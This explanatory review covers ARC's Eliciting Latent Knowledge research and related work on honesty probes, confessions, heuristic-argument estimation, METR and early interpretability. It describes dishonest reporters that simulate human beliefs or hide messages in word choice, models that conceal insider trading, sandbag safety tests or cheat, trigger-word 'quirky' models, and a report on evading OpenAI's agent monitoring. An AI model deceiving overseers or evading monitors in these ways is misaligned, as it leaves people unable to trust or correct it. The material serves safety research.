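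ARC worked on ELK with pencil and paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a reporter that gives a plainly false answer even though the predictor has the right one. Unless the builder can show that this world is impossible, the proposal fails, even if the world is very unlikely.

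ARC insisted on the worst case for two reasons. It feared that a method suited to AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and no time to find another. It also thought the strict rule would make research faster, since a team can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay from the time, praises this as a remedy for a field where people could easily spend years on "fake progress". The drawback is that a breaker can reject a method that would have worked on every network anyone ever trains.

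The builder's most natural move is to collect better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, steal the diamond with a trick that other people would miss, and then label the case correctly. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get that case wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of. This reporter gives the right answers in training but still misses a theft that relies on physics nobody knows.

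The operator could use debate or amplification to learn more. Even assuming that these methods worked as well as anyone could hope, ARC found a counterexample. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, people who use no more computing than their competitors will always know less than the predictor.

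ARC then looked for a penalty that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers in training. Suppose developers choose the reporter *R* that minimises

loss(*R*) + *λC*(*R*)

where *C*(*R*) measures how complex the reporter is and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. With equal losses, the simpler reporter wins. The builder expects this to be the translator, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator only has to record where the predictor keeps a few facts. If the predictor stores the coordinates of every object, a short rule can say whether the diamond is in the room.

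The breaker imagines a predictor that represents the world as atoms. The translator then needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and a longer rule if the predictor uses something even further from everyday objects, such as quantum fields. The translator therefore grows more complex as the predictor does, while the simulator's complexity depends only on how people think. If the predictor is large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator, so the penalty favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the example was unrealistic, but existing networks are so hard to read that translating them might already take a very complex rule.

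The builder could instead penalise a reporter that works equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. A translator who renders it fluently is making things up. But a dishonest reporter could memorise how to recognise its own predictor and output nonsense when paired with any other. If a short description is enough to identify the predictor, this adds little complexity to the reporter.

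### A theorem about feedback

ARC suspected that better data would never be enough and that any solution would have to depend on the network's internal structure. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, so an honest system can be mistaken. In their model of training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.

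Suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty. Her training labels are all right, but she would miss some very subtle bugs. A system that finds bugs and a system that predicts her labels would both score perfectly in training. According to the theorem, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce the one that predicts her labels. If some of her training labels are also wrong in a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will reproduce those mistakes.

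The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training of this kind cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often it would produce honesty. In real training, gradient descent also reaches some solutions much more easily than others, and nobody knows whether honest solutions are among the easier ones to reach. The proof also avoids the problem about atoms and diamonds by assuming that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues do not propose a solution, but their result gives researchers a good reason to look inside the network.

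### What the prizes bought

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose ways to make a model report what it knows. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a strategy that survived every known counterexample, and a particularly promising or original one could earn $50,000. The contest was mostly a way for ARC to find people it might hire.

The first round of the ELK contest brought 30 proposals from 25 people and cost $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks, now at Anthropic, won the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody had won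 the $50,000 prize.

One group of entries relied on continuity. For example, a robber might hide the theft of a diamond by putting up a screen that shows the untouched room. He takes one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator's answer stays "the diamond was stolen" until the screen goes up too fast to see, then jumps to "the diamond is safe", while a direct translator's answers hardly change. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely moved. The breaker replied with a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

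Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI system found its answers useful. But a dishonest reporter could hide messages for that system in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where people cannot check the answer, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Entries defeated by this simple trick could get an honourable mention. To win a prize, an entrant had to block the obvious hiding places, so that the breaker needed a further pessimistic assumption to defeat the proposal.

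ARC had already thought of most of these approaches and was surprised by how many entrants arrived at the same ones. Some approaches and several counterexamples were new to it. The contest also helped ARC recruit Jacob Hilton, a first-round winner who later joined. It cost less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI, but it did not produce a solution.

When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%. After the contest, when the team had spent about nine months on the problem, his co-author Mark Xu put the chance of a full solution at about one in three. Xu thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not met a fundamental obstacle. ARC kept looking for a solution through its work on heuristic arguments.

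Some people doubted that ARC was asking the right question. One commenter thought the worst-case rule excluded the most promising solutions, because data never fully determine what a model learns and any remedy has to assume something about its structure. Soares, by contrast, expected an AI system's abilities to grow suddenly at some point, and its concepts to change with them, so a reporter that had worked until then would fail just when people needed it. If the reporter's abilities grew as quickly, people would have to find a way to keep it honest too.

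### Looking for truth inside a language model

Experimenters adopted the name for a more modest problem. In late 2022, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt published contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method of searching for a language model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. CCS doesn't use human labels, so it can't learn errors from them.

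The researchers take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They run the model on both versions and record the activations. They then subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself gives nothing away. Finally, they train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "no" version, the loss is

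(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term of the loss rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 50% to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.01, while 0.9 and 0.8 contradict each other and give 0.49 + 0.64. A consistent probe with all its answers reversed has the same loss, so somebody still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

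Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted a model to give wrong answers, which suggested the activations still contained the right ones. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes CCS as the basis of the group's work on ELK.

But many things besides truth are consistent. A Google DeepMind team including Sebastian Farquhar, Zachary Kenton and Rohin Shah proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no property of a question can minimize the loss equally well. If *h*(*q*) is any property that is either 0 or 1, with *p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*), then the two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The loss is therefore zero whether *h* is the right answer or something irrelevant.

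A simple probe can't represent every such property, so the team also ran experiments. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, probes that should have learned whether each review was favourable often learned which word it ended with. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned her opinion. The team concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. This is a particular problem for ELK, because what a human would believe is also a consistent feature and may well be prominent. Separately, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes that seemed to recognise true statements could fail on simple negations of them.

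### Models with a known quirk

To test such methods, researchers needed models that gave false answers while demonstrably having the true ones. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI built a set of these "quirky" models by training language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on text without "Bob" and checked whether the probes still found the right answers when "Bob" appeared and the model's own output was wrong.

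They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the model's truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than any in the probes' training. The harder test is closer to ARC's problem, because developers would also have to train on easy questions and rely on the results for hard ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processing inside the network, flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

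The truth was probably easy to find in these models' activations, because their trainers had taught them both right and wrong answers, with a single name to switch between them. The best probes were also trained on correct labels, which CCS was designed to do without. Meanwhile, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had built a closer imitation of the vault. In its four datasets, several measurements indicate that something happened, and a detector has to determine whether it did or somebody tampered with the measurements. Redwood's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but still made errors.

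### Lie detectors for larger models

By 2025, researchers could test probes on models that deceived people without being triggered by a code word. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One set of training examples told the model to be honest or dishonest. They then placed the model in situations where it hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

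Serious deception may be so rare that nearly all of the probe's alarms would be false. If ten conversations in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A company might still use it to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but Apollo's researchers judged that it didn't perform well enough to be a robust defence.

Later that year, a broader test called Liars' Bench produced less encouraging results. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models, and the lies vary in motive and in whether they are about the world or the model itself. The three detection methods tested on it systematically missed some kinds of lie. They did worst where nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether the model had lied, which is also where a probe would be most useful.

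Probes give only a number, so other researchers have trained models to explain activations in words. Adam Karvonen and colleagues published work on such models, which they call "activation oracles", in December 2025. They insert activations from one model into a second model and ask the second model a question about them in ordinary English. They train the second model on examples with known answers, such as what instructions the first model had received. The oracles could then uncover things that did not appear in the text, including a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks.

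An activation oracle is close to what ARC called a reporter, and ARC's objection applies to it. Its trainers reward it on questions they can answer. An oracle that gave the explanation people find most plausible could pass the same tests, then might mislead them about a model whose reasoning they do not understand. Karvonen's results are evidence that oracles can generalise to some new tasks, but the researchers could check those tasks because they had planted the secrets themselves. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a network's activations without starting from a specific question.

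### Training models to confess

OpenAI tried a different approach in December 2025. After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers asked it for a "confession", an account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had cut corners. A judge model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted affected the reward for its original answer. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it had cheated.

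In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model disobeyed and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model often confessed without it. OpenAI's researchers attributed many of the missed cases to the model not recognising that it had done anything wrong.

Confessions are useful where a model can describe its own misconduct and somebody can check the description. They depend on it being easier for the model to admit a fault than to invent a story the judge would accept. That is probably true of crude cheating, because the evidence is often in the model's written reasoning or code. It is less likely to be true when a model has misled people about something the judge does not understand. The judge's mistakes would then enter the training, just as human mistakes do in ARC's vault example.

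Tests of honesty have a related limit. In the MASK benchmark, a model is asked a question neutrally, then put under pressure to say something else, and a contradiction counts as a lie. This separates lying from ignorance fairly well, but a model that gave the same false answer both times would pass as honest. Developers can still train against the lies that such a test catches. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents up to 48 hours to find better ways of training small models. The agents worked on ten failings, including saying something false under pressure. For every failing, their best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the method for deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

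Chen and colleagues chose those failings because public benchmarks could show whether a method had worked. They contrasted them with problems such as ELK, where people cannot easily supervise the research and might miss an automated researcher's errors.

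## What did the Alignment Research Center's later theory achieve?

ARC never found a way to train a reporter that was sure to give true answers about the diamond in the vault. In 2022 it tried a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for the reason behind the predictor's forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Ordinarily the reason is that the diamond stays where it is, but after a clever theft the camera is showing a picture placed in front of the lens. If ARC could explain the forecast in ordinary cases, a program could check whether the same explanation covered a new case and raise an alarm if it didn't. This would not require people to label cases they cannot judge.

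ARC then needed a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to use. Nobody can prove much about what a large network does, so in its 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, ARC proposed a weaker standard than mathematical proof, the heuristic argument. By May 2026 this work had led to an algorithm that predicts the average output of one simple kind of network with less computation than running the network many times. The algorithm depends on the network's weights being random, so it does not yet work on trained networks.

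### Estimates that need no proof

A heuristic argument gives a best guess, which further information can change. It begins by presuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For two such quantities *X* and *Y*, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

*E*(*XY*) = *E*(*X*) × *E*(*Y*)

Mathematicians have long used this kind of reasoning on twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one *n* in 13.8², or one in 191.

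If *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to one in 95. Only a third of starting numbers give a pair with no multiple of 3, rather than the four ninths expected if the two numbers were independent. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to one in 127, and making the same correction for every larger prime gives about one in 145. These steps don't prove anything about twin primes, but each uses more of their structure.

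ARC wants to treat neural networks the same way, guessing a network's behaviour from its weights and improving the guess as somebody points out structure. It believes that a badly wrong heuristic guess always has a structural reason, which a better argument could include.

ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic". It has no formal definition, but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose you want to know what share of them have an even number of prime factors. You check 100 numbers and find that 60 do. If you treat those 100 as a random sample, your estimate is 60%.

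A mechanistic estimator could instead presume that half of all the numbers have an even number of factors, and that the answer for one number gives no information about the others. The 100 checks then settle only those 100 cases, so they move the estimate from 50% by about one part in a hundred million. The estimator may still choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest are similar.

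This caution is useful against deceptive alignment, but it also delays correct conclusions. If a program always returns 1, a mechanistic estimator cannot predict this from 100 outputs of 1 until it has an explanation of why.

### Why ARC set out to compete with sampling

For its first few years, ARC had no standard for deciding whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is that a mechanistic estimate can do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing budget.

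Suppose you run a network on 1/*ε*² random inputs and average the results. With *ε* = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. The expected squared error of the average is *ε*² times the variance of the network's output. According to the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that takes no more than about the same time and satisfies

(estimate − true average)² ≤ *ε*² × variance

The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, which can be about as long as the list of the network's weights. An unhelpful explanation could state the true average. To rule that out, ARC gives the network a second input that sets the context, and requires one explanation to work well on average across randomly chosen contexts.

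ARC believes the principle because it thinks a real pattern must have a cause. Imagine a circuit with 100 binary inputs that seems likely to output 1 half the time but actually does so 49% of the time. Random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten inputs affect the output, an estimator given this fact can calculate the exact frequency by trying all 1,024 combinations of those ten.

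The benefit could be much larger for rare disasters. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ random tests to see one. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with around three million tests in total, and multiply the results. Developers could train the system to lower this estimate even though nobody had observed the catastrophe.

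Real networks will not divide up so neatly, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because only an algorithm would need to use it. ARC's plan differs from most interpretability research in this respect.

ARC also hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because these have so much structure. This is still a bet. When a contestant asked what it was based on, someone at ARC cited examples where the principle seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning.

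The new goal made it much easier to tell whether the research was succeeding, because researchers can compare a mechanistic estimate with a sampled one by proof or experiment. ARC credits this goal with its fastest progress since 2022, including methods that keep up with sampling on random logic formulas and several other mathematical problems.

### From one neuron to a whole network

ARC's main test case is the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

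A network of width *n* has *n* neurons in each layer. Suppose its inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Developers often start training with random weights of variance 2/*n*. Each first-layer neuron adds up *n* terms, each with variance 2/*n*, so its weighted sum *z* has mean 0 and a variance of about 2.

You can calculate this neuron's average output without running it. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, the average of ReLU(*z*) is the integral of *z* times its probability density over positive values, which comes to

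*E*[ReLU(*z*)] = *σ* / √(2π)

Here *σ* = √2, so the answer is √2 / √(2π), or about 0.564. If you ran the neuron on 100 random inputs instead, your average would typically be off by about 0.08. You would need about 10,000 inputs to get the typical error down to 0.008.

The second layer is harder because its inputs are no longer Gaussian. A ReLU neuron outputs zero half the time and a positive number otherwise, so its distribution is lopsided. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds 0.5 times one such output to −0.3 times another. If the two outputs are independent, the sum has a mean of 0.113 and a variance of 0.232. Treating the sum as Gaussian gives an average of 0.254 after ReLU, but the correct average is 0.221.

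To reduce such errors, ARC tracks more than means and variances. It uses cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how strongly two neurons vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, in single neurons and in combinations of two or three. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian. In the example with two inputs, correcting for the third and fourth cumulants lowers the estimate from 0.254 to about 0.24.

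Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in the 2022 paper, passes these numbers through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum is easy to handle. If *h*ᵢ is the output of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight, the next neuron's sum has

mean = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *E*(*h*ᵢ)

variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ Cov(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. Another set of formulas estimates how ReLU changes them. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the last layer, where it reads off the mean.

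The algorithm cannot keep every cumulant, because a layer of width *n* has roughly *n*ᵈ cumulants of order *d*. A layer of width 256 has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances and about 17 million third-order cumulants. ARC therefore stops at an order that depends on the computing budget. This works in a wide random network because each neuron adds up so many small contributions that its sum is close to Gaussian, and the cumulants the algorithm leaves out are usually small.

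### What ARC showed in May 2026

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this method beats sampling in theory and in tests. One run of a network of width *n* takes on the order of *n*² steps, because each layer has *n*² weights. To reach an error of about *ε*, sampling needs 1/*ε*² runs, or *n*²/*ε*² steps, while ARC's algorithm needs only *n*/*ε*² steps.

The algorithm takes fewer steps than sampling because passing a cumulant through a layer takes roughly *n* steps, whereas passing a sampled input through takes *n*². If the algorithm tracks about 1/*ε*² cumulants and sampling uses about as many inputs, then with a width of 256 and *ε* = 1/256, sampling needs about 256⁴ steps, or 4.3 billion. The algorithm needs about 256³, or 17 million, which is 256 times fewer. These figures ignore constant factors, which can be large, and assume the number of layers stays fixed.

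ARC therefore also measured performance on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. Its best algorithms beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. If you take 10,000 samples, you will probably never see a one-in-a-million event. With about as much arithmetic as those samples require, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%.

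ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. ARC hopes eventually to train larger models this way, because the estimates could account for a rare but terrible outcome that never appears in the training examples.

Counting arithmetic operations makes the algorithms look somewhat better than they are in practice. They often took longer than sampling on a real computer, since ARC had made no serious attempt to make them run efficiently on hardware. They also get worse as networks get deeper. For any fixed number of layers, the theory guarantees that the algorithm outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough, but it does not specify that width. Nobody has yet matched sampling on random networks whose depth increases in proportion to their width.

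### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC was very confident that others could improve on its algorithms, so it launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd in May 2026. Entrants had to predict the average outputs of random networks within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They could use sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible methods not to use it.

A warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. The leading entries appeared to combine variants of ARC's cumulant method with small networks that had learned to correct its estimates. Phase 1, which ran until the end of July and offered $50,000 in prizes, kept the width but increased the depth to 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling instead.

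These methods were cleverer than running the network on random inputs. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs careful treatment. According to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 entrants and wrote up the contest, several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spaced almost as evenly as possible. Another team replaced every approximation in a standard formula-based method with the true value and found that even then the method would have come only about fifth.

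That result counts against ARC's expectation for deep, fairly narrow networks, at least with current techniques. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist. jamesrahenry also found that sampling began to outperform the mechanistic method at about 24 layers for networks of width 64 and at more than 48 layers for width 1,024.

Phase 2 offered another $100,000 in prizes. The organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive, and the change had that effect. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a solo entrant ranked about tenth in September, reported a score about 200 times better than plain sampling. The score combines squared error with the share of the budget used, so this does not mean the estimates were 200 times more accurate.

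ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed compute budget on these networks. The entrant 504aldo got a version of it to run on about a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing information from earlier layers. 504aldo also found that much of the useful fourth-order information could be reconstructed from the covariances with a single number per layer. This halved the score without using more compute, but nobody has explained why it works. Entries higher on the leaderboard were more accurate and used less compute.

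Submissions closed on 17 October, and one participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The September ranking was provisional, because AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by rerunning each team's final entry on networks that entrants had not seen. The organisers had already removed two entries from the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard. Their scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain.

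Even without a final ranking, the contest gave ARC a score that a computer could calculate, which its ELK prizes could not. Entrants could therefore have AI systems try many ideas. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while the entrant chose the directions and ran the experiments. ARC had wanted to find out how much AI systems could contribute to such a problem. It was less sure that it would learn general lessons from their solutions, and the unexplained number in each layer illustrates why.

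### What ARC has not solved

Random networks do nothing useful, so the theory has to extend to trained ones before it can make any AI system safer. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each step of training would require a small update to the explanation. ARC expects updating the explanation through training to be much harder than the base case.

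The current algorithm assumes that complicated departures from a Gaussian are small, but training can make one of them very important. For example, a network might misbehave only when 50 particular neurons are all active at once. This would barely affect the averages and covariances, so the algorithm would miss it unless given an explanation that included it. In 2025, ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights was trained. It made substantial progress but did not fully solve even that case.

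Winer, who writes for himself and not for ARC as a whole, admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. ARC's best guess is that a good explanation will be some kind of compressed description of the weights. Winer thinks simple solved examples would be a huge gain, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

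Finding the structure may also require watching all of training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's reasoning were scrambled that well in its weights, nobody could feasibly recover it by inspecting the finished network. ARC therefore plans to record each new structure as training creates it. This would not help someone who has only the finished model and no record of its training.

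Another gap is that ARC's theorem assumes the inputs are Gaussian noise, whereas people send a chatbot homework questions and requests for advice. No one can work out from first principles how often each kind of request will arrive, so developers would have to measure it. Winer considers this acceptable because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. ARC has spent little time on this problem or on deciding exactly which behaviour its estimates should reward.

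Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), the idea that led from ELK to heuristic arguments, has made the least progress. Nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work," Winer writes, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly put it aside while they study why networks perform well.

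ARC's newer plan might avoid the need to judge each suspicious output. If developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophe accurately enough, they could train a model to reduce it. They would still need a definition of catastrophe that a capable model could not exploit, which is very similar to a problem ELK was meant to help with.

### The evaluations team that became METR

ARC's largest practical effect so far probably came from a separate team. Beth Barnes, who had studied debates between people while working at OpenAI, built a group at ARC to test whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves to other computers or acquiring money. The group tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023. That December, it became an independent nonprofit, METR.

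By late 2026, METR had more access to leading AI companies than almost any other outside group. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. That month, METR also published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described several ways an AI agent inside OpenAI could have avoided the company's monitoring in July 2026.

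Funders who supported ARC for its theory also helped to start METR, one of the main organisations that check AI companies' safety claims. But METR's success is not evidence that heuristic arguments work, because its evaluators learn about a model mostly by running it, which is the method ARC's theorists are trying to improve on.

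## Did early interpretability pay off?

Mechanistic interpretability began with the hope that people could read a network's weights roughly as a programmer reads code, whereas ARC is willing to accept explanations that only an algorithm can use. The field has grown from a handful of researchers in 2020 to hundreds, and one of its simplest tools exposed a serious flaw in the safety tests of a leading model. But nobody can yet read a whole network of any useful size, and in 2025 one of the field's best-known teams dropped that goal.

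### The original bet

Biologists learned a great deal once microscopes let them see cells, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying neural networks in similar detail. Most researchers wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, but Chris Olah's team at OpenAI was willing to spend thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that recognises what is in a photograph.

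"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) made three claims, which it called speculative. The first was that a network is made of features, meaningful properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. If a layer had only two neurons, you could plot its activity as a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature would be an arrow on that sheet. The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. The third, called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

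The team's best evidence came from neurons that detect curves. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images contained curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that excited the neuron, it responded less and less, and the detector for the next angle began to respond instead. The weights were also consistent with detecting curves. A curve detector took its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, and its positive weights lay along the shape of the curve. The team then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, without copying the trained ones, and the result behaved much like the original.

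The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. Researchers had found a few simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks. If universality were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

Some neurons were also hard to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections. The network also had a clean car detector in one layer, but spread the information about cars across neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. The team called this superposition.

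### From OpenAI to Anthropic, and a call for proposals

OpenAI paid for this research. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI began in 2017, so some philanthropic money probably supported it indirectly. According to Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Olah had started on the problem at Google, and the founders of Anthropic made it a central part of their new company in 2021. They also moved from studying image models to studying language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published the group's first circuits paper on language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in December 2021. The mechanisms that Anthropic's researchers found early on included one for continuing a pattern. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and reaches "Harry" again, this circuit finds the earlier "Harry" and copies the word that followed it.

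Open Philanthropy made a more direct bet that autumn. It invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning and offered applicants up to $1 million over up to two years. Olah (2021) wrote the call's section on his field, *Interpretability*. He was most concerned about problems nobody had thought to test for, including deceptive alignment. Programmers catch unexpected faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and he wanted researchers to turn a network's weights into algorithms that an auditor could read in the same way.

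Applicants had to study a network without assuming what they would find, using methods that could plausibly lead to explaining all of it. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part to a loose account of the whole. He suggested three tests of full understanding: explaining every neuron in terms of the previous layer, explaining every weight, or writing a working copy of the network by hand without consulting the original. Researchers had roughly passed all three for the curve detectors.

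Early interpretability researchers were a long way from explaining large models. By Olah's count, they had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the best-understood network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped that networks would have structure that shortened the work. For example, he imagined finding that 0.1% of a model did all its social reasoning, so that an auditor could look there for signs of deliberate deception.

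Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $14.5 million in grants from the call, a figure that later rose to $15.7 million. The grants covered several kinds of research, and only five of the 23 recipients Open Philanthropy now lists were working on interpretability, all five at universities. One of them, David Bau of Northeastern University, later received another $562,128 for work on large language models. Another, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, co-authored Anthropic's next major paper. The grants helped to build academic groups, but Anthropic ran and paid for most of the experiments that defined the field over the next three years.

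### Three features in two dimensions

In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the researchers showed on very small networks how superposition can arise. Their network compresses a list of features *x* into fewer numbers, then tries to recover the list:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and *b* is an adjustable constant.

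Suppose there are three features and only two neurons to hold them. Two features could each have a neuron to themselves, but then the third would be lost. If the features are equally important and rarely active, the best arrangement is to point all three away from each other like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is active, the neurons hold (1, 0). To read each feature back, the network computes how far this point lies along each arrow, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, leaving 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three features exactly from two neurons.

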